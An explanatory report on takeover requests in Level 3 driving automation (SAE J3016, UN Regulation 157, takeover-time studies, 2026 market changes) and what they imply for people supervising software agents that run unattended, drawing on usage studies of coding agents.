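# Takeover requests and fallback-ready users when AI agents work unattended

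## What Level 3 driving automation expects of the person in the driver's seat

A takeover request is a signal from an automated system telling a person to take over its task. The idea comes from driving automation. A car with Level 3 automation drives itself on certain roads under certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive again within seconds of a signal. Software agents, AI models that carry out multi-step computer tasks by themselves, raise a related problem because they too can reach a point where they should not continue without a person. Whether a takeover request would help there depends on what it requires of the person who receives it, and engineers and regulators have worked out those requirements most fully for Level 3 driving.

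A driver sits in a motorway jam with a Level 3 system switched on and reads the news on the car's central screen. Her system works only in dense traffic, so when the jam clears, the news disappears, a warning sounds and a message tells her to take the wheel. She looks up, sees a lorry ahead and a free lane beside her, and drives on.

Before going to bed, a developer tells a coding agent to merge the duplicate customer accounts in his company's database. Around three in the morning, the agent comes to 400 pairs of accounts that share an email address but have different billing addresses. They may be duplicates, or they may belong to couples who share a mailbox, and the agent can't tell which from its instructions. When the developer next looks at a screen, at seven, he will find a half-merged database and won't be able to tell at a glance which accounts the agent has already changed or why.

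### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Each level describes how the work is divided between a person and a system. The levels don't rate quality, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 in this scheme.

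At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and steps in when it goes wrong. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, people who have to pay attention are still driving, even if the car helps a lot. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, so the person no longer has to supervise it but remains the fallback for situations it can't handle. At Level 4, the system is its own fallback, and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger who may sleep.

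| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback-ready user |
| 4 | System | System | System |

J3016 calls the job that changes hands between a Level 3 car and its user the dynamic driving task. It covers all the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, braking and accelerating, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not cover choosing the destination, waypoints or departure time. SAE International classes those choices as strategic and treats them as the user's, even where navigation software does part of the work.

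A system performs this task only within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. These may include road types, speeds, weather, time of day, or clear lane markings. The limits of the domain are not always sharp. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, it uses a digital map and follows the vehicle in front. It sends the person a takeover request only if the lines stay obscured for longer.

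Normal operation ends when the car is about to leave its domain or when something in the automation or the vehicle fails. The fallback is the response to either event. A person who performs it can continue the trip by hand or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the person makes this choice. Some Level 3 cars can pull over on their own when there is an empty hard shoulder next to them. As long as they cannot do so in every case, they still need the person, and SAE International does not allow the term partial Level 4 for them.

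A request to intervene, SAE International's term for a takeover request, is an alert from a Level 3 system that the person should promptly perform the fallback. A Level 4 car may sound an identical alert near the end of a motorway, but that alert is not a request to intervene because the system does not depend on a response. If the passenger sleeps through it, the car will bring itself to a safe stop.

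J3016 expects the person in the driver's seat to be receptive, meaning that she can be relied on to turn her attention appropriately to something that calls for it. Receptivity requires less than monitoring, since people notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without keeping watch on either. The stimulus doesn't have to be an alert. If a front tyre bursts, a receptive person feels the car pull to one side and intervenes whether or not the system has sent a request. If the glass falls out of a door mirror on an open motorway, she is not expected to notice, because the loss is not apparent from her seat and does not affect the automated driving.

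A fallback-ready user is someone who, while a Level 3 system drives, is qualified and able to operate the vehicle and is receptive to takeover requests and evident failures. This person normally sits in the driver's seat, but SAE International also allows for a remote user, who would drive the vehicle over a wireless link after a request. The user may also take over without a request. A Level 3 system must then hand over control immediately, whereas a Level 4 system may briefly delay doing so, for example in a tight bend.

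"Fallback-ready user" names a role, which a person keeps even when failing to perform it. SAE International gives the example of someone who improperly falls asleep at Level 3 but remains the fallback-ready user. Manufacturers assign the level according to how they intend the feature to work, and no set of tests can conclusively establish the level from outside. J3016 is therefore good evidence of what Level 3 designs require of users, but not of whether users do it.

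J3016 also doesn't put a number on the time budget, the time between the request and the moment when the person must be in control. A Level 3 system must send its request early enough for the person to respond appropriately, and it keeps driving for "at least several seconds" afterward. In SAE International's example of a failed radar sensor, the system slows the car for several seconds and then leaves the driving to the person. A car at 130 km/h covers about 180 metres in five seconds. Experiments are needed to show whether drivers can be ready in that time. According to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*, Mercedes-Benz, the first carmaker to win approval for a Level 3 system in the United States, is shifting its focus there from Level 3 to Levels 2 and 4.

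These definitions all come from the April 2021 edition. A standards catalogue now lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, as the current revision. Its summary gives a new plain description of every level. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, and a person has to drive after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle, which is the same division of roles as in 2021. The summary warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, so it does not show whether the wording of terms such as receptivity has changed. SAE International says the new descriptions are meant to make the differences between levels easier to understand. They are needed because the taxonomy is written for experts, but journalists and the public also use it (Kim, 2026).

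### From transition demand to standstill

J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. Binding rules come from type approval, in which authorities clear a vehicle model before it goes on sale. For Level 3, the relevant text is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. Drivers may activate them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the version that entered into force in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A broader rule is coming. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (宋, 2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was approved in June 2026.

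The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The sequence begins when the system detects an event that requires one. Some events are planned, such as the car's exit from the motorway. Others are unplanned but likely enough that designers must account for them. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry.

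As soon as the demand starts, any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving must shut that content off, which is why the driver in the jam lost her news article. This removes a distraction and probably also works as a warning. The system must also be able to operate whatever she needs to resume driving, such as the lights, wipers and demister. The system keeps driving for as long as the demand lasts, an interval the regulation calls the transition phase. If she does not react, the warnings escalate.

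A takeover request is of little use if nobody is there to receive it, so the car also has to check that the driver is available. SAE International calls this monitoring the user and regards it mainly as a countermeasure against misuse and over-reliance, useful chiefly at Levels 2 and 3. Field evidence on Level 1 features has not shown much misuse, and from Level 4 upwards the system can reach a safe stop without anyone's help. Level 3 designers therefore measure, at least crudely, whether the person is fit to fill the role instead of simply trusting the role description.

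If the driver fails to resume control during the transition phase, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that minimises danger to the occupants and other traffic and can stop the car. A severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power supply, triggers the same manoeuvre. The UN regulation goes further than SAE International's J3016 by requiring an automatic response to an unanswered request before a lane keeping system can be approved. At Level 3, J3016 makes the person responsible for achieving a minimal risk condition, and it treats an automatic stop in lane after an unanswered request as an optional feature outside its taxonomy.

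When a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent it, the regulation requires the system, not the driver, to carry out an emergency manoeuvre. At 5 m/s², the braking formula *d* = *v*²/2*a* gives a stopping distance of about 28 metres from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h, ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect. The system must deal with a stationary obstacle that appears within that distance. The transition demand is for problems that develop more slowly, which the system can handle for a while but not to the end. The driver can override the system throughout, and an on-board recorder stores the data needed to reconstruct how driver and system interacted.

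### Agents whose users are elsewhere

A software agent is usually built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A second program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a terminal, a file system or a web browser. The model writes a command, the second program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or some limit stops it. The resulting sequence of actions is the agent's trajectory. For the duplicate accounts, the agent might list the database's tables, write a script that finds matching email addresses, do a trial run on a copy, and then merge the real accounts pair by pair until it reaches the 400 awkward pairs.

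A user can follow all this as it happens, reading each command before or just after it runs. This resembles Level 2, where the machine acts and the person watches. Under asynchronous supervision, the user instead starts the agent, does something else, checks in occasionally, reads messages when they arrive and reviews the result at the end. The agent does all the work for a stretch, as a Level 3 car does all the driving, and the user steps in when the agent cannot or should not continue alone. The developer in the example has arranged his night this way. Unlike a Level 3 driver, though, he doesn't have to stay in a particular place while the agent runs, and he never agreed to be reachable at three in the morning.

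### What Level 3 takes for granted

Takeover requests work on the road, to the extent they do, because of four conditions. SAE International spells out some of them, and the others are so ordinary in a car that nobody needed to write them down.

1. **A receptive person.** The definition of the fallback-ready user contains this condition outright. She sits within sight and hearing of the alert, and the car can check that she is there.

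2. **A known time budget.** J3016 gives only the lower bound of several seconds, but whoever designs a Level 3 system has to settle how long it can go on driving after a request, and can then build the warnings around that interval. The budget holds because the system keeps control while it runs down.

3. **A scene the person can read at a glance.** J3016 contains no such condition, but the short time budget implies it. Someone who has been reading can take over within seconds only if nearly everything she needs to know is visible from her seat: the lane, the speed, the vehicles around her. What the car did ten minutes earlier hardly matters.

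4. **A general skill sufficient to continue.** The fallback-ready user must be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle", and a person who can drive this car in ordinary traffic can also drive it away from the spot where the system gave up. She does not have to learn how the system was driving or why it chose its lane, and she already knows the destination, because she chose it.

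## How long drivers need to take back control

SAE International's "at least several seconds" is little help to an engineer who must decide how far ahead of a closed lane the warning should sound. To set this time budget, she needs to know how long drivers take to act (the takeover time) and how well they drive afterward. A driver can act well within the budget and still take over badly, for instance by braking so hard that the car behind hits hers.

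### What the clock records

The International Organization for Standardization defines takeover time as the interval from the start of a takeover request to the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel or when she presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, say it starts with the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They prefer this definition because drivers get their hands and feet into position in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps by reflex, so that time is a poor measure of what a particular situation demands.

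Crossing the 2-degree or 10% threshold shows that the driver has changed the car's course or speed, but not whether she knows why the system handed back control or has noticed a motorcycle beside her. A startled driver who jerks the wheel crosses 2 degrees sooner, and so records a shorter takeover time, than one who checks her mirror first. In an often-cited experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers 5 or 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h. The drivers acted after 2.10 and 2.89 seconds on average, well within the time allowed, but Gold and colleagues judged that even those given 7 seconds understood the situation poorly.

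Takeover quality is harder to compare across experiments than takeover time. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and found no agreed standard among them. Some researchers judge a takeover by the minimum time to collision, the smallest margin in seconds by which the car avoids hitting something, and treat a large margin as a good sign. Others object that drivers often achieve a large margin by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for them. Researchers have been able to pool far more evidence about takeover time because it is always measured in seconds.

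### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Most of that range comes from differences between the experiments. In the slowest condition, participants saw a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds because they had no reason to hurry. In one of the fastest, they had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. The figure of 2.72 seconds therefore depends on which conditions researchers happened to test, and would have been higher if more experiments had given drivers a minute's notice.

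To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as one scenario with and without a device in the driver's hand. These are the average differences:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
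| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so designers cannot measure takeover time once and treat it as fixed. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction, from earlier research on braking, between the ability to act quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before she touches the controls. Across all the studies, takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds where urgency was low. A short takeover time can therefore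 be a sign of danger, since drivers act fastest when they are closest to a crash, and several experimenters recorded severe braking or steering under short time budgets.

A handheld device slows drivers mainly because they have to put it down and move their arms, which in one experiment took longer than noticing and understanding the signal. The UN regulation requires the car's built-in screens to switch off, but this doesn't turn off a phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not be allowed to use handheld devices if urgent requests can occur, and suggest that a mounted display could be safer for reading or watching films.

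Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, a gain about as large as the delay from holding a phone. Practice is also relatively easy to provide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training would help more than inventing new kinds of alert, provided the alert includes a sound or a vibration, since a driver absorbed in a film can miss a light on the dashboard. They found no consistent effect of age, even though six studies compared groups whose average ages mostly differed by several decades. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

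### How much time to allow

Most experimenters test a fixed time budget, often 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can suit both a driver who is watching the road and one who is texting, and propose that the car should set the budget afresh for each request:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from what it knows about the traffic and what its cabin sensors and cameras record about the driver's hands and eyes. The buffer is extra time that allows for prediction errors and lets the driver settle into driving before the system reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten studies that recommended a time budget and reported takeover times. On these figures, drivers need more than twice as long to take over well as to touch the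 controls.

The 6-second figure is less certain than it looks, because in eight of the ten studies the experimenters recommended the longest time budget they had tried or an even longer one. An experimenter who tries 4 and 7 seconds and finds 7 better hasn't learned whether 10 would be better still.

A worked example shows how the formula behaves. A driver on a busy motorway is holding her phone when a request sounds. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model starts from 2.15 seconds, its estimate for an urgent request with a sound, a driver looking at a fixed screen, and no other traffic to consider. In the model, each change of condition multiplies the time. A handheld device multiplies it by 1.26 and other traffic by 1.20:

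2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 s

Adding the 6-second buffer gives a budget of 9.25 seconds. That is too long for the request to count as highly urgent, which Zhang and colleagues define as a budget of 8 seconds or less. In the model, drivers with between 8 and 15 seconds take 1.28 times as long to act, so the prediction rises to 4.16 seconds and the budget to 10.16. The new budget is still between 8 and 15 seconds, so the prediction needs no further adjustment. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 367 metres in 10.16 seconds, so its sensors or its map must reveal the problem from at least that far away.

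This budget is more than twice the average takeover time, but some drivers take much longer than average. Takeover times are right-skewed, which means that most are clustered at the fast end and a few are much slower, because reaction times have a minimum but no fixed maximum. Suppose the times in the example have a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. Li and colleagues (2018) measured a similar 1.84 seconds among older drivers who had been reading and who took 4.33 seconds on average. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 2,300 would still not have acted after 10.16 seconds. With the same average and spread on a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, the figure is about one in 110.

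Drivers who take over just in time are also at risk. Researchers who compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds between taking over and reaching the obstacle to keep collisions below a preset rate. On the log-normal curve, about one driver in eight would have less than that. Giving 99% of drivers at least 4 seconds would require a budget of about 14 seconds, or about 500 metres at 130 km/h. If the budget equalled the average takeover time, with no buffer, about 42% of these drivers would take over too late.

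The percentages depend on the assumed curve and spread, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because the rare extreme cases cause the accidents. They also found that conditions with a high average had a wide spread, so the average can still serve as a warning. But no realistic time budget covers a driver who has fallen asleep, so the car needs an automatic stop for that case.

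### Can a time budget be too long?

Liang and colleagues think that giving every driver a great deal of time, to accommodate the slow ones, would backfire. They propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. When the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, she overreacts or crashes. With a longer budget, she has time to look around and the outcome improves. Past a certain point, she can't use any more time, and the outcome slowly worsens.

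The decline happens because an early request can look like a false alarm (Huang and Pitts, 2022). If a driver looks up from her book and sees a clear road because the closed lane is still a kilometre away, she may go on reading. Long time budgets are also inefficient, since the driver takes over while the car could still drive itself. The right budget depends on speed. In one study, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

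Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak, and then decline. There is good evidence about short budgets but much less about long ones, because few experimenters have tried them. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and concluded that 10 seconds was both safe and efficient, with little gain in safety beyond that. Older participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and they expect safety itself to stay high after the peak. They call for simulator experiments that test the hypothesis with budgets from very short to excessively long. On the present evidence, too short a budget is more dangerous than too long a budget, which is mostly an inconvenience unless drivers learn to ignore the requests.

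Adaptive budgets also make it harder to assign blame. After a crash, a driver might say that the budget was too short for anyone in her position. If the budget was long, the manufacturer could say that she ignored the request, and she could answer that months of early warnings had taught her not to hurry. Liang and colleagues expect such disputes to depend on what the car's data recorder stored.

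### Simulators and real roads

Almost all of these figures come from driving simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat the same near-crash safely, but they distort takeover times in several ways, some making them longer and others shorter.

Participants in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may respond less urgently than on a road, which would make simulator times too long. Other features of the studies make the times too short. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, and drivers speed up with practice. Researchers also left participants who never reacted out of the averages, a serious omission when the purpose is to learn how often nobody takes over. Few papers recorded how drowsy the driver was or how long the car had been driving itself, though both probably matter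 on a long motorway trip. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulator results may still give the right direction for an effect even where the size is wrong. It is safe to conclude that holding a phone slows a driver down, but the figure of 1.33 seconds may not hold on a motorway.

Records from real cars show faster responses. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Manufacturers normally pay trained people to watch the road in their test vehicles, and someone already watching can respond sooner than someone who is reading. In Zhang and colleagues' model, moving from Level 3 to Level 2, where drivers have to watch the road, cuts the baseline from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds. The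 road data therefore probably reflect attentive test drivers more than Level 3 customers who are reading, and they don't show that simulators exaggerate takeover times.

### Level 3 on the market in 2026

Cars sold with Level 3 systems might have supplied the missing evidence, but the two carmakers that offered them in Germany withdrew them in early 2026. Mercedes-Benz went first, leaving its Drive Pilot system out of the revised S-Class in January. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the system had worked in the United States only on certain motorway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Customers who bought the hardware also paid $2,500 a year to use it. Company representatives told WardsAuto that Mercedes had reassessed American regulation, which requires approval state by state, and the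 system's value to customers. They called the withdrawal a pause because the company is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which will need duplicate steering, braking and power systems.

BMW followed in February, when it dropped its Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The option cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It also needed expensive lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. Its replacement is a Level 2 system that steers at up to 130 km/h, but the driver must watch the road and can no longer read in traffic jams. BMW charges €1,450 for this system in another model, the iX3, about a quarter of the price of the Level 3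 option.

None of the companies blamed drivers who failed to take over. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) argues that the early systems worked technically but couldn't pay for themselves. Stellantis, which had also announced Level 3 plans, shelved its programme in 2025 because of cost, complex validation and weak interest from buyers. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that the company would pursue Level 3 again if a viable business model appeared.

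The withdrawals therefore don't prove whether takeover requests work. The cars were few and slow, and a driver who takes over at 60 km/h in a queue faces a much easier task than the one in the worked example. The takeover request may still have contributed indirectly to the commercial failure. Manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system drives, so they confined their systems to the easiest conditions. Each time the system reached the edge of those conditions, the driver had to put her film away and drive, and S&P Global reports that regular deactivation disappointed customers. A system that is safe to take over from may therefore hand over control too often to be worth €6,000.

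Activity has since moved mainly to China. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, one for up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing and the other for up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing. According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, the person in the driver's seat may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten their seat belt. If the car detects any of these, it issues a takeover request. Private customers can't buy either model, as a Changan manager explained in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. Only the operators of the pilot scheme may run them.

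China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 autonomous driving takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma* reports that if a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request within 10 seconds, the car must move to the roadside where it can and stop with its hazard lights on. In the worked example, about one driver in a hundred would still not have touched the controls after 10 seconds.

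Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, but the permit does not allow it to sell them (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). On 17 November 2026, the Chinese brand Stelato announced Level 3 tests on intercity motorways at up to 120 km/h (JawaPos, *Mobil China Mulai Bisa Nyetir Sendiri di Jalan Tol*). Three days later, Mercedes announced German approval for door-to-door assisted driving, for which the driver remains responsible (CNA, *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*).

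In the United States, General Motors confirmed in October 2026 that the Cadillac Escalade IQ will get automated driving in 2028, according to Infobae's *Autos que manejan solos y pueden hacer mandados* (2026). The company had announced the system as "eyes-off" a year earlier. It will alert the driver by sound, vibration and display when she needs to take over, and will look for a safe place to stop if she doesn't respond. Sterling Anderson, the executive in charge, is sceptical of the fallback-ready user. He argues that expecting drivers to be ready at a moment's notice has proved ineffective, and he wants a clearer boundary between the car's driving and the person's, Jacobs reports in *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

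## Users of software agents who are away or busy elsewhere

In the takeover experiments, every driver sat in front of the controls when the request came. The user of a software agent may be at her desk, in a meeting or asleep, and a takeover request has a different chance of working in each case. Four states cover most of the possibilities:

| State | Follows the agent's steps | A signal gets through | Can turn to it in time |
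|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receptive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reachable but occupied | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Absent | No | Not until the user returns | No |

A user's state depends on the request as well as on the user, because "in time" means within the time budget. A developer who reads her messages once an hour is receptive to a question that can wait until the afternoon, but she is probably absent if the agent needs an answer about a payment form that expires after ten minutes. Designers of Level 3 driving systems rarely face this complication because their time budgets are all a matter of seconds, while an agent's can run from seconds to days.

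A busy user may still be receptive to a takeover request. A Level 3 driver reading the news is busy, but she will stop reading when the warning sounds. An occupied user is doing something she can't or won't interrupt, so she may see the request and decide to leave it for an hour. An absent user makes no such decision, but the agent receives no reply in either case unless the occupied user can answer "later".

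### Which of these users are fallback-ready?

SAE International defines a fallback-ready user as one who is qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive. In *Level of Driving Automation*, Simmons Wavelength's summary of the roles at each level, the driver checks that the vehicle is ready, decides whether to switch the system on, and becomes the fallback-ready user by switching it on.

The developer with the duplicate accounts is asleep with his phone on silent, so he can't be reached until seven. Starting the agent didn't make him its fallback-ready user, so he isn't failing in that role as a Level 3 driver who dozes off would be. The agent has no fallback-ready user. With the ringer on, the request would get through, but he would still need several minutes to wake up, find his laptop and remember what the agent was doing. That delay would be far too long in a car, but it may be acceptable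 if the database can safely wait an hour.

A manager giving a presentation in a meeting sees the agent's message on her phone at once, but her laptop is showing the slides. SAE International would probably not count her as a fallback-ready user, because she will not leave the meeting promptly and, with only a phone, she couldn't "operate the vehicle" even if she did. She could tap a button to answer an approval request, but she couldn't repair a half-finished script.

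When a user is running seven agents, her readiness to take over from any one of them depends on whether the other six need her. She is awake, at her desk, skilled, and expecting messages, so she would meet every part of the definition if she were running only one agent. But the definition concerns the user of one vehicle. When two agents request a takeover at the same time, one has to wait because she is occupied with the other.

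Many software teams have an on-call rota, under which one engineer at a time agrees to answer alerts within, say, 15 minutes, day or night. That engineer comes closest to the fallback-ready user, having accepted the duty, knowing the time budget and carrying a device that receives the alerts. The engineer can fill this role from home, since SAE International allows for a remote user. The role belongs to the engineer on call, not to the whole team. If the agent posts its request in a channel that eight people read, each may assume that someone else will answer.

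Someone who takes over an agent's task without having set it doesn't know its purpose the way a driver knows where he is going. They can stop the agent and protect the database, but they can't tell whether two customers who share an email address are a couple.

### How people supervise coding agents

Records from coding agents give some idea of how often users are in each state. The largest set is in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its researchers measured turns, which start when Claude Code begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic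 suggests the fall may have come from a rapid influx of new users and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off for a whole session, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On that account, experienced users still supervise, but by watching, or by a mixture of watching and being receptive, instead of by approving each action.

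The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Both are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so the people who auto-approve may not be the same people who interrupt. The auto-approval study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them.

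The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic classified, the agent offered a choice between approaches. In 12%, it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic does not claim that the agent chose good moments to ask.

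*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures. It collects almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, with data up to September 2026. Its analysis of turn lengths and interruptions covers only the Claude Code sessions, to allow comparison with Anthropic. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took under a minute and a half. One in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. A 55-minute turn is as long as 165 median turns, so a count of turns hides much of the time agents spend working alone.

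The two datasets conflict on how often the agent asks for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic had reported that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. There are several possible reasons for the difference: the developers who share their logs are early adopters working on public projects, the software had changed by the later period, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. It isn't clear from the evidence which of these explains the gap. Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. Most supervision in these sessions was therefore a reply to finished work, and the user was usually there to reply soon after the agent stopped.

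All of these are interactive sessions, in which a person types an instruction, waits and types another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 such sessions up to April 2026. The typical session had only about four turns, and each instruction set off around ten actions. The report excludes non-interactive use, such as agents that another program starts, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. An overnight job may appear in the interactive data as one very long turn, but turn length measures how long the agent worked, not whether the user was present.

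Anthropic's February study also looked outside Claude Code, at nearly a million individual actions by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic also could not link the actions into sessions, so it could not tell how long any agent ran before somebody looked.

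### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Users who stay at their desks still have to decide what to do while an agent works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls these gaps of a few seconds to a few minutes "micro-waits". The researchers interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten said they often watch the agent to catch mistakes, although most found its running commentary hard to follow. Eleven said they switch to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. None of them could predict how long a wait would last, which made it hard to choose something to do in the meantime.

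Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window that lists decisions the agent has made and suggests ideas for the next step. Users can ask it questions, but it can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people built small web tools or made short videos, once with Sidecar and once without it, and waited for the agent 119 times in total. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without it. Participants spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They felt less scattered with Sidecar (a median of 3 instead of 6 on a seven-point scale), but they rated the mental demand higher, at 5 instead of 2.5.

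Six participants used Sidecar to notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. In effect, the panel kept people watching who would otherwise have wandered off, and watching is tiring. The experiment was a single session with set tasks, and five participants said the tool's novelty affected how much they used it. Time in the agent's tab also wasn't always time spent watching, since one participant stayed there but picked up a phone.

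Without Sidecar, people who left the agent's tab had two things to monitor at once, according to Pu and colleagues, because the agent might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. One participant said, "your vigilance is everywhere". This differs from both watching and being receptive. A Level 3 driver can read the news because she expects the car to alert her. An agent user who isn't sure that a signal will reach her must keep checking, so she loses much of the free time the agent was meant to give her. A reliable signal would probably help, although Pu and colleagues did not test one.

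### Several agents at once

Waiting also leads people to start a second agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers with long experience of running agents side by side. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. The most that each developer had run at a time ranged from three to eight, except for one who had sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They arranged their windows so they could see them all at a glance, and watched for a spinner to stop. Requests for clarification and error messages needed the quickest response, but these were also the signals the developers missed most consistently. They sometimes opened a window and found an agent that had been waiting for an answer.

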